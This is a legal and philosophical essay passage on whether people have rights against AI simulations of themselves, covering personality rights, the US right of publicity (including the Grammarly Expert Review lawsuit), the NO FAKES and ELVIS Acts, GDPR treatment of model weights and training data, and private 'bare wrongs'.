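The usual reply to the argument is that style and opinions are shared, learned and hard to delimit. That they are shared is not a strong objection. Thousands of therapists recommend gratitude exercises, and many American professors have Seligman's cadences, but the combination of his views, examples and phrasing may still be his alone, just as a face can be distinctive even though other people share its features. It also matters little that style is learned. People learn their accents too, and the Beijing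 court counted intonation and pronunciation style among the things that made Yin recognizable.

A more serious problem is that a style is hard to delimit. A judge can compare a face with a photograph, but nobody can say where Seligman's way of thinking ends. A student who worked with him for ten years may answer most questions about happiness much as he would. If Seligman had a right over his patterns of judgment, the student might need his permission to give her own opinion. Copyright law does not protect styles and ideas for much the same reason, since later writers need to use them. The face-swapping ruling supports the same conclusion, because a turn of phrase is at least as separable from a person as a costume is.

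This is a good reason to reject a right over a style or an opinion as such, but a much weaker objection to a duty not to simulate a particular person. The people who built the Seligman chatbot deliberately imitated him. A court could tell whom they were imitating without defining the boundaries of his style, just as it could tell whom the bookkeeping app's companion was supposed to be. The student wouldn't breach this duty, because she speaks for herself even when she agrees with him.

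The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that manner and judgment should count as ways of using someone's identity when a creator aims to imitate that person or an audience recognizes them. Manner will usually be the better evidence, because listeners recognize a favorite phrase more easily than a pattern of decisions. But showing that a simulation uses someone's identity doesn't show that the use is wrong. The cases of Soraya, Yin and He also involved a false attribution, a commercial product or an invented intimacy. A labeled, free and harmless simulation has none of these, so a claim against it needs another basis.

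### Which acts the existing rights cover

Personality rights best cover the act of running a simulation or publishing its output. In Germany and China, the person being simulated must be recognizable but doesn't have to show that the operator made money. In Germany, that person's interests must also outweigh free expression.

Building a dedicated simulation of someone breaches their personality rights in some cases. China's civil code bans making a portrait of someone without their consent, and this applies to a face given to a chatbot. The code extends the protection to voices, so cloning a voice should be a breach too. No comparable rule mentions a text-only imitation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that secretly taping a conversation violates the speaker's personality right, even before anyone else hears the tape. Someone could argue that secretly building a simulation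 of them is similar. The comparison is imperfect, since a tape captures what someone said in confidence, while a simulation might be made entirely from published books. The Danish draft wouldn't cover building a simulation.

Personality rights have covered training only where people could recognize the person in the resulting product. China IP Law Update's *China’s Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case* (2024) describes Yin's case as a ruling against using her voice to train an AI, but adds that the infringement depended on how similar the output was to her voice. Training a general model on Seligman's books does not in itself produce anything in which people could recognize him. His latent presence in the finished model gives him no better claim, because the model does not show anyone his name, face or manner until someone asks it to imitate him. A company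 could become liable by designing and promoting a product for impersonation, as the bookkeeping app's owner did, but that liability would come from what it invites users to do.

An unnamed imitation can be a breach if people still recognize the target. This is fairly settled for voices in China, where Yin won even though the app sold her voice under another name. For text it would depend on the details. A woman's friends may recognize her in a nameless chatbot that mentions her job, her street and her usual jokes, and the Beijing court's test doesn't require the whole country to recognize her. If her ex-boyfriend built the chatbot from her messages alone and never shows it to anyone, no one else can recognize her. The Danish bill wouldn't help her, and the Chinese rules on portraits and voices would apply only if he had also used her picture or recordings of her. In Germany she could try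 the general right of personality, but a court would have to extend it.

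## The right of publicity and the sale of identity

The nearest American equivalent to personality rights is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It is a matter of state law and varies by state. It grew out of an argument about hurt feelings, and people can now license it for money.

### From hurt feelings to baseball cards

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about gossip columns and new cameras that could photograph people without having them sit for a portrait. Courts already stopped people from publishing another person's private letters, and usually explained this as protecting property. Warren and Brandeis rejected this explanation because courts also protected letters with no market value. They argued that the law was protecting an "inviolate personality", and that it should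 also protect people from the mental distress caused by other unwanted publicity.

In 1902, New York's highest court ruled by four votes to three that people had no legal right to stop advertisers from using their picture. A flour company had put a picture of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. She said that people who recognized her had jeered at her and that the distress had made her ill. After a public outcry, the state legislature passed a statute in 1903 that forbade using a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute, now sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, has since been extended to voices. Under it, Roberson would not have had to prove her distress, but she would have had no claim if a newspaper had printed the picture with a news story.

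The right to privacy, meant for people like Roberson, did not suit people who wanted publicity. Haelan Laboratories had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to sell their photographs with its chewing gum, and its rival Topps then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a player who signed with Haelan had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading his privacy, so Haelan had no right it could enforce against anyone else. In 1953 a federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank observed that such pictures didn't hurt ballplayers' feelings, but that the players would feel deprived if companies stopped paying for them. He held that a person has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, separate from his right to privacy, and can grant it exclusively. He called this a "right of publicity" and thought it didn't matter whether anyone labeled it property.

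In practice, the right of publicity works much like property. A company can buy an exclusive license and sue competitors who infringe it, and in many states the right passes to a person's heirs. The typical harm has changed from humiliation to a lost fee, so the right protects some targets of simulation better than others. Stephen King can show what his name is worth to a publisher, but a woman whose ex-boyfriend has made a chatbot of her has lost no fee, and he isn't selling anything.

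New York's highest court later held that the state has no right of publicity beyond its statute, but many other states have adopted such a right. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, counts more than 30 states with right of publicity statutes.

### Imitation without a name or a face

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backup singers and told her to imitate Midler's recording as closely as she could. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture. California's publicity statute didn't help her, because it covered only a person's actual voice. But in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that California's judge-made law forbids deliberately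 imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

*White v. Samsung Electronics* (1992) went further. Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside the letter board from *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show on which Vanna White turned the letters. The caption was a joke about the show still running in 2012. The same appeals court decided that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the statute, but that a jury could find Samsung had used her identity, because the gown, wig and letter board together identified only her. The court feared that if it protected only a fixed list of features, clever advertisers would use one that wasn't on the list.

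In 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski dissented from the full court's refusal to rehear the case. He thought the decision made it unlawful for advertisers merely to remind people of a celebrity. Copyright leaves room for later creators, for example by not protecting ideas, but he saw no such limits on White's new right. He also pointed out that viewers could identify White mainly because of the letter board, since without it the robot could have been almost any blond woman in evening dress. In his view, the court had given White a right in "what she does for a living" rather than in who she was.

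Simulation adds to the worries about making the right of publicity either too narrow or too broad. If the law covered only names and faces, a company could sell advice from "the professor who founded positive psychology" and Martin Seligman would have no claim. But a simulation mostly copies what its target does, such as counseling people or editing drafts, and a right over those activities could keep competitors out of a whole line of work.

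A recent case about voices shows that the line can't be drawn only by asking whether a product depends on people thinking of the target. That test would separate Samsung's joke, which worked only if readers thought of White, from sound advice about an opening paragraph, which works just as well whoever it brings to mind. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, concerns two voice actors who are not celebrities, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. They say that representatives of Lovo, a text-to-speech company, bought recordings from them for $1,200 and $400, telling Lehrman that they were for research and Sage that they were test scripts for internal use. They say Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

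The judge rejected most of the actors' trademark and copyright claims but let their claims under sections 50 and 51 proceed. He was deciding only whether the facts they alleged, if true, would give them a case. Lovo's customers didn't need to have heard of Lehrman, because they were paying for a good voice that happened to be his. For voices, then, New York's right can cover selling the copy itself as well as trading on the person's fame.

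### Grammarly's unwitting experts

In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly added a feature called Expert Review for subscribers paying $12 a month. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued over it on March 11, 2026. According to her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a subscriber who uploaded a draft saw a message that the software was finding experts to review it. The software might then display a message that it was "applying ideas from Julia Angwin", and short comments such as "Lead with personal stake" would appear beside the text under her name. Clicking on a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, and the subscriber could insert an example of it into the draft.

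The other experts included Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the list also included lesser-known academics, and that Grammarly appears to have asked none of these people. Angwin learned of it from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, who had found himself among the experts too. In an essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026), she called the product "a deepfake of my mind".

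Nobody seems to have built a dedicated model of Angwin. In The Verge's interview *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive of Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, said the names came from popular language models. The feature in effect had a model choose the people who would be most useful to comment on a piece of writing, then draw on their works to produce comments. Grammarly was selling an ability that general models already had.

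Angwin sued in federal court in New York for herself and everyone in the United States whose name the feature had used without consent. She relies on New York's sections 50 and 51, California's publicity statute and California's judge-made right of publicity, and alternatively claims unjust enrichment. Schneider notes that most courts apply the law of the state where the person lives, which could be a problem for the California claims, since Angwin lives in New York. She argues in her complaint that most of the wrongful conduct took place at Superhuman's headquarters in California. She wants damages, the company's profits from the feature and a court order against further violations.

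Some of the harms she describes are commercial, such as the fee she never received. Others concern the advice Grammarly attributed to her. The software inferred it from her published work, and she might disagree with it entirely. A student who followed it and got a bad grade might blame her.

Superhuman at first let people opt out by email, which helped only those who knew that Grammarly was using their names. It then withdrew the feature. Schneider dates the withdrawal to the day Angwin sued, but Mehrotra says the company announced it well before then.

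Mehrotra has apologized and called Expert Review a bad feature, but he maintains that the lawsuit has no merit. He says Grammarly credited people and did not impersonate them. According to him, each suggestion was marked as inspired by a particular person and linked to a specific work, and notices made clear that the company had no relationship with the experts.

This would be a good defense against a charge of deceiving users. But Nilay Patel, who interviewed Mehrotra and was one of the experts, pointed out that the suit is about using people's names commercially without their consent. New York's statute doesn't require anyone to have been confused. Schneider explains that if a use counts as advertising or trade, the company is liable unless it has written consent.

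If the facts are as Angwin describes them, her New York claim looks strong. Superhuman's better argument is that crediting a source isn't a use for trade, and a paid research service can surely name who wrote the articles it finds. But an ordinary citation tells readers where a writer said something, and Angwin never gave the advice that appeared under her name. Mehrotra conceded that it is very hard to tell from people's published writing how they would edit someone else's. Patel read out an edit attributed to him and said he would never have given it.

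The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists the March filing but no ruling, and no court is known to have decided whether Superhuman broke the law.

### The NO FAKES Act and Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Congress has been considering a national right since 2023. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that the version introduced on May 20, 2026, as S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House, was the bill's fourth appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, although several senators worried about its effect on free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On June 24 the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, reported the amended bill to the full Senate. It still needed to pass both chambers and be signed by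 the president. Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, was negotiating with the White House to include it in a larger package of AI laws.

The U.S. Senate's amended *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give everyone, famous or not, a property right over digital replicas of themselves. The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. It must be part of a recording, image, video or transmission in which the person didn't perform, or whose character has been materially changed. People could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it outright while alive. It would last at least ten years after their death, and up to 70 if their heirs kept using it.

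Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorized replica available to the public would be liable, even if they earned nothing from it. So would anyone who knowingly distributed a product or service designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, or marketed for that purpose. Websites that host users' uploads would be liable only if they failed to act after a notice. Minimum damages would be $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 for most companies. A website that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Labeling the replica as AI would not be a defense, unlike under the Danish draft.

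In an essay passage quoted by FlowingData, Angwin objects that the bill is too narrow to cover the use of people's names in text services like Grammarly. She was writing about the 2025 version, but her objection also holds for the 2026 text, which leaves out text-only chatbots. The Seligman chatbot would become a digital replica if someone gave it a realistic clone of his voice and put it online, even if its advice stayed the same.

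The omission probably won't hurt Angwin's case, because the bill would override some state claims over voice and visual likeness but not claims like hers over the use of a name. The omission matters more to people in states with weaker laws and to those whose imitators aren't making money. Adding names to the bill would solve only part of the problem, because a text chatbot can imitate someone recognizably without using their name. The bill also wouldn't stop anyone from making a replica and keeping it private, even one with a cloned voice.

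Tennessee passed a similar law, the ELVIS Act, in 2024. The state already gave people a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, mainly against their use in advertising. The new act added the voice, whether real or simulated, and forbade publishing, even outside advertising, someone's voice or likeness without authorization. It also covers anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. Both laws let record companies enforce the rights of artists they have under contract.

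Tennessee's law protects names, which the federal bill does not, but only against certain commercial uses. A Tennessee writer in Angwin's position might be able to sue over the use of her name to sell the service. She would have trouble suing over the imitation of her judgment, because neither the law nor the bill treats a way of thinking as part of a person's likeness.

### Whether the right could reach the model

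Superhuman could probably have avoided the New York claim by removing the names, even if it had kept the same language model, drawn on the same articles by Angwin and sold the same advice as coming from "an investigative reporter". Schneider writes that copyright risk often arises when a company trains a model, and publicity risk when it designs the product. A right of publicity claim against the model itself would need a justification that still applies when nobody uses Angwin's name.

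The reasoning in *Haelan* supports a claim against being simulated when the model itself is the product being sold. Anyone selling a product whose value comes from a person's identity should need that person's permission, and Lovo was allegedly selling a clone of Lehrman's voice. An order against selling that clone would in effect be an order against a simulation made specifically to copy him. The federal bill and the ELVIS Act take the same approach to software made for copying a particular person.

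This reasoning is much harder to apply to a general model. Customers pay for a system that can write code and translate French, and very little of the price depends on its ability to imitate Angwin. California's statute forbids knowingly using someone's name or voice "on or in products", and one could argue that she is in the product. But as with personality rights, nobody sees her name just because the model is able to imitate her. If that ability counted as "use", everyone the model had learned enough about to imitate would have a claim, and the right would regulate training rather than commerce.

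The right is also meant to protect people's incentive to develop a talent. In 1977 the US Supreme Court let Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, sue a television station for broadcasting his entire 15-second act, since people who could watch it at home might not pay to see it. A model that edited as well as Angwin could take her customers too, even if it never mentioned her. But the station had shown Zacchini's own performance, whereas a model writes new comments. If losing customers to an imitator were enough for a claim, Angwin could also sue a human editor who had learned from her articles. Kozinski's objection fully applies here. The same difficulty arises when an employer replaces workers with copies of them.

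Warren and Brandeis thought people should be able to decide how far others learn their thoughts, so they might well have objected to a private chatbot that correctly guesses what a woman never told her ex-boyfriend. That objection wouldn't depend on a sale, but American publicity law largely dropped this concern when it came to focus on trade.

Courts haven't settled whether the developer of a general chatbot is itself using Angwin's name for trade when the chatbot answers as her at a paying user's request. Mehrotra said that Expert Review gave people the same experience they would get by asking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for such feedback. If he is right, those services also put her name on advice she never gave, and they charge many of their users. The main difference is that Grammarly chose her name and presented it to its customers, while a chatbot's user supplies the name. As with the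 Chinese bookkeeping app, the case against the developer would be much stronger if it promoted the imitation.

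## Data protection and what a model holds about a person

Personality rights and the right of publicity mostly depend on someone being recognizable to an audience or useful to a seller. EU data protection law applies earlier, usually from the moment a company collects information about a person. Its main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018 and puts duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything done with that data, including storing it and training a model on it.

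The GDPR protects only living people, so it no longer protects Daniel Dennett. It also exempts purely personal or household activities. A man who builds a chatbot of his ex-girlfriend from their old messages and shows it to nobody is probably exempt, although the company whose service he uses is not. He loses the exemption if he puts the chatbot online for anyone to use.

### When information relates to a person

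The GDPR defines personal data as any information "relating to" an identified or identifiable human being. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained "relating to" in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same exam four times and wanted to see his script. The Irish regulator told him that exam scripts generally weren't personal data.

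The court disagreed. It held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The content of Nowak's answers reflected his knowledge and perhaps also his "intellect, thought processes, and judgment". The examiners collected the answers to assess him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments related to Nowak too, even though they were the examiner's opinions and so also related to the examiner.

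A simulation's answers differ from Nowak's because the person simulated never gave them. Suppose an online service runs a simulation of a woman, and her ex-partner asks it whether she ever loved him. It answers, "No, I stayed out of pity." The content of this answer is a claim about her feelings, the service produced it to tell him what she would say, and he may act on it. Under *Nowak*, any one of these links is enough to make the answer information about her, even if it is also information about a model.

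A model's answer about a person can be personal data even if it is false. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be pointless if only true statements counted. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, takes the same view of AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), noting that people may be able to extract from a model personal data that is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically.

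The link to the person is weaker when a virtual Martin Seligman recommends a gratitude exercise to a stranger, since the content is mainly about gratitude. If the service presents this as what Seligman would recommend, it still makes a claim about him. Without his name or anything else that identifies him, the same sentence is just advice. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that a person's opinions are necessarily linked to that person because they express that person's thinking. That reasoning doesn't cover a simulated opinion, so a court would have to examine the opinion's content, purpose and effect.

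*Nowak* also helps show when a simulated answer is inaccurate. The court said that candidates can't use the right to correction to fix their wrong answers, because the script is meant to record what they knew at the time. But if the examiners mixed up the scripts and filed someone else's answers under Nowak's name, the data would be inaccurate. A poor simulation's errors tend to lean toward what similar people think, so presenting its output as the target's views is similar to filing other people's answers under the target's name. If the operator records the output only as a model's guess, the record may be accurate even though the guess is wrong. An operator might therefore avoid part of the duty of accuracy by labeling its outputs as guesses.

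### Whether the weights contain personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, then storing the model counts as processing that data, and people may have rights against the model itself as well as its output. Germany's regional regulators enforce the GDPR against most companies. One of them, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that the weights of language models contain no personal data. The argument is based on how models process text. A typical model breaks the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also appear in many other words, and learns in training that "ller" often follows "Mü". The commissioner considers this a fact about German rather than about anyone called Mia Müller.

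The Hamburg commissioner contrasts tokens with data that the CJEU has treated as personal, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, whose function is to point to a particular person or their property. On this view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and a company does not break the law merely by using a model that another developer trained unlawfully.

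The point about tokens proves little, because a text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which is about anyone, and the file as a whole can still contain personal data. The commissioner's better argument is that training text is hard to get back out of a model. Unlike an encrypted file, a model has no key that restores the original text. Researchers have made models reproduce pieces of it, but under the law a means of identification counts only if someone is reasonably likely to use it. The commissioner thinks these attacks take too much effort to count. The queries for one attack cost only $200, but there were 25 million of them, and the attack also took considerable expertise and a comparison with nine terabytes of text.

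This argument is reasonable for obscure people but much less convincing for Seligman, since anyone can learn about him by asking a chatbot. The commissioner notes that output can match the training data by coincidence, but a correct account of someone's whole career is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The EDPB declined to give one answer for all models. Under its test, a model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data went into its training:

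- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

To decide whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. They take into account cost, time, available technology and who has access to the model. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. The developer has to document why it thinks the model is anonymous. If regulators can't confirm that it is, they may find that the developer has breached its duty to show that it complies with the law.

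A general chatbot that can recount Seligman's life would probably fail this test, but a stranger who once wrote three forum posts may still have nothing in its weights to correct or delete. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between the Hamburg view and the view that the whole model is personal data. It argues that a model contains only the few personal data it memorized because they appeared often in training, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. This seems the most accurate description of how such models work, and it gives famous people more grounds for complaint than private ones.

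Data protection law applies more clearly to models built to simulate a particular person. According to the EDPB, a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data about people in its training data. One example the EDPB gives is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic that voice. The same reasoning should apply to a model fine-tuned on someone's emails to mimic how they write. Data protection law therefore covers building a text-only simulation, whereas the Danish deepfake bill and the NO FAKES Act do not.

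The EDPB's opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. Later developments have mostly gone against the Hamburg view. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a public consultation. That November, a Munich court ruled in a copyright case against OpenAI that the model's weights contained song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. Copyright and data protection have different tests, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that text disappears once a model has broken it into tokens. *EDPS v SRB* gives the Hamburg view some support. It held that data with the names removed can be personal for someone who can identify the people concerned but not for someone who can't, so whether a model contains personal data may depend on who holds the model.

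### Training on public posts without consent

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but developers can't realistically ask everyone who has written something online. Most rely instead on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if it passes a three-step test. A consumer organization sought an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, applied the test and refused the injunction on May 23, 2025.

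The test first requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product. The court accepted this interest as legitimate, and the EDPB also says that developing a conversational assistant, for example, may qualify.

The processing must then be necessary, meaning that it serves the purpose and no less intrusive method would do. heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the judges had no doubt that training required large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably and completely anonymize. They saw no equally effective alternative that would intrude less.

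Finally, the court weighed Meta's interest against those of its users. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* explains that the court looked mainly at the consequences for users and what they could reasonably expect. The court thought that disclosing the posts posed no additional risk because they were already public. Meta had also taken steps to remove identifying details, and users could keep their data out by objecting or making their posts private. The court found that users could expect AI training from June 10, 2024, when Meta announced its plans. According to BDK Advokati, the court could not establish that users had expected it when they wrote older posts, but it still concluded that Meta's interest prevailed.

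The point about consequences is sound if the worry is that a model will repeat a post, but weaker if the worry is simulation, because a model can infer things from public posts that their author never made public. heise's *Cologne ruling* also reports that, in the judges' view, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data protects people who appear in other users' posts only once they ask for the removal of their data, though the judges weren't entirely sure of this. Someone who has never used Facebook is unlikely to know that there is any data to remove. The decision is final in the urgent proceedings, but the parties can still litigate the matter in full, and other courts can decide differently.

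A dedicated simulation would be harder to justify under the same test. A company selling advice from a virtual Seligman has a real interest and needs data about him to imitate him, but it could offer advice about happiness without imitating anyone. The balance of interests would also be less favorable, because the effects would fall mainly on one person instead of being spread over millions of users. People who publish books expect readers and critics, but hardly a product that answers questions in their place. A commercial simulation would therefore often need the target's consent, while a small research project would have a better case for going without it.

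The EU may soon amend the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data for AI. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut companies' compliance costs. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their position (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under their text, companies could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data without consent when developing and operating AI (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already rely on this basis, but the new article would settle the dispute over whether they may.

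None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. The privacy organization noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The dispute over model weights would continue because the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

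### What a private person can get from a developer

Suppose a nurse in Utrecht has posted for years on a gardening forum under her own name. She asks the developer of a popular chatbot for a copy of her data, and asks it to correct and erase what it holds about her and to stop processing it. A real complaint suggests what would happen. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for all their personal data used in training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the case and closed it in May 2025, according to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025).

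*Access.* OpenAI gave the complainant a copy of the personal data it held, but explained that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, and it didn't find the complainant's, but it couldn't find every passage that mentioned them. The nurse would probably get her account details and little from the training data. She would get nothing readable from the weights, since no part of them is a file on her. She can ask the chatbot about herself, but that won't show her what it has told other people. An EU task force on ChatGPT has concluded that developers can't use technical impossibility as an excuse, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, but that conclusion doesn't make it possible to find every passage about her.

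The right to *correction* is the most useful one against a model's output. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint noyb (2025) filed for him, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave his hometown and number of sons. He contacted OpenAI and received a standard reply.

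On March 20, 2025, noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, fine-tune the model to stop it producing false results about Holmen, and restrict the processing of his data in the meantime. It also suggested a fine. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argues that a disclaimer doesn't satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule. The Hamburg commissioner would let Holmen demand correction of the output but not of the model, while the EDPB's approach might allow him to demand both.

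It isn't clear where the false story came from. Journalists at The Decoder couldn't reproduce it, and without the full chat history they couldn't rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts had influenced it. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off. OpenAI later released a model that searches the web, and noyb accepts in the complaint that this might make the story less likely to appear again. noyb still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing. Ireland's regulator now leads the case, and the last update in noyb's log is from June 30, 2025.

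*Erasure.* The nurse can demand erasure only on certain grounds, for example if the developer processed her data unlawfully or has no good answer to her objection. The developer can delete the posts it finds in its training data, but this doesn't change a model it has already trained. The EDPB says that regulators may order a developer to erase a whole dataset or even the model, but they must consider whether this is proportionate, given the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data involved and what is technically feasible. A regulator is unlikely to order the deletion of a general chatbot over one woman's gardening posts. She might more realistically get a filter on output about her, or an attempt at unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen her data.

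The nurse has a right to object to the processing of her data whenever a developer relies on legitimate interest. She has to give reasons based on her own situation, and the developer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. In the Dutch case, OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. A filter like this may miss what friends and strangers have written about the nurse, and it doesn't change existing weights.

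These remedies might not prevent a simulation of her. If someone pastes her forum posts into a prompt, the model can imitate her even if its weights contain nothing about her. She would then have to take action against whoever controls that use, and if that is a private person at home, the household exemption may apply.

Her rights also protect her less if nobody enforces them. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, and that the fine had been the only final decision by any European regulator about ChatGPT's launch period. Regulators have achieved more by pressing companies to change their practices. OpenAI introduced an opt-out from training after Italy temporarily banned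 ChatGPT in 2023, and X permanently stopped using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok after the Irish regulator took it to court in 2024.

### The right to reasonable inferences

The GDPR gives people some control over the processing of their data, but not a right never to be modeled. Developers can process data without consent if their interests are strong enough, and a person's objection can fail for the same reason. A law about information in general probably has to allow this, because an absolute right against being modeled would stop banks from estimating whether customers will repay loans and doctors from estimating whether patients will take their pills.

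But one can accept this and still think the law gives too little guidance on which inferences are acceptable. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They found that people have weaker rights over what others infer about them than over the data they provide. In a 2014 case, for example, the CJEU held that the legal analysis of someone's application for a residence permit was not itself the applicant's personal data, so the applicant had no right to access it.

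Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right against "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterward.

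Suppose an employer simulates job applicants from their old posts to see how they would handle an angry customer. Under the GDPR, the employer may be able to argue that it has a legitimate interest in hiring well. Under the proposed right, it would also have to show that the simulation predicts how applicants handle angry customers. That would be difficult, because simulations in the interview study were poor at predicting what people do with money. The employer would also have to justify basing a hiring decision on posts written for friends.

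The proposal would do little about an ex-partner's chatbot, because he isn't making the kind of decision it covers. Its reliability requirement would also protect people less as simulations improve. If the employer's simulation became accurate, an applicant would have to argue that posts written for friends are the wrong basis for a hiring decision even when they predict her behavior correctly.

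## Whether simulation wrongs a person who is not otherwise harmed

Laws on identity and data mostly address something other than the imitation, such as a misled audience, a lost fee or the files a company keeps. A case with none of these makes it easier to judge whether simulating someone can be wrong in itself.

Suppose that Ruth has written a newspaper column about books for thirty years. Tom, a former pupil of hers, fine-tunes a model on her columns on his own laptop. It answers much as she would, and a banner above every reply labels it a simulation. He spends an evening asking it about novels Ruth never reviewed, then deletes the model. He tells nobody and treats Ruth no differently afterward, and she never finds out. Publicity, deepfake and data protection laws would hardly apply to Tom, because his simulation is private and only writes text, but he might still have wronged her.

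Philosophers call a wrong that harms nobody a "bare wronging". A common example is a trespasser who walks through someone's house without damaging anything. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that making a private deepfake can be a wrong of this kind. He starts from a case devised by the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man uses pictures a woman has posted online to make a pornographic deepfake of her. She can never find out about it, and nobody else can ever see it. Öhman thought most people would still feel that the man had done something wrong. Kirkpatrick agrees, but concedes that some people don't share this intuition and that his account is for those who do.

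Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, considers a case much closer to Tom's, in which someone uses a detailed simulation once in private and deletes it, and the target never learns of it. He thinks this may still infringe the target's autonomy, but only weakly.

Öhman's case is better evidence about pornography than about simulation. Stone's *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* reports that Benn, a philosopher, argues that using anyone's likeness in deepfake pornography requires their permission. Someone can accept her argument and still think Tom did nothing wrong that evening.

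Ruth might be upset if she found out about the simulation, but her reaction alone can't show that Tom owed her anything. It could be a sign that he had wronged her. Thomas Nagel pointed out that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that it would be odd to think their unhappiness is what makes it bad. But Ruth might be just as upset to learn that Tom had dreamed about her, and Martin Seligman was pleased to discover a chatbot modeled on him.

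### Control over how one appears to others

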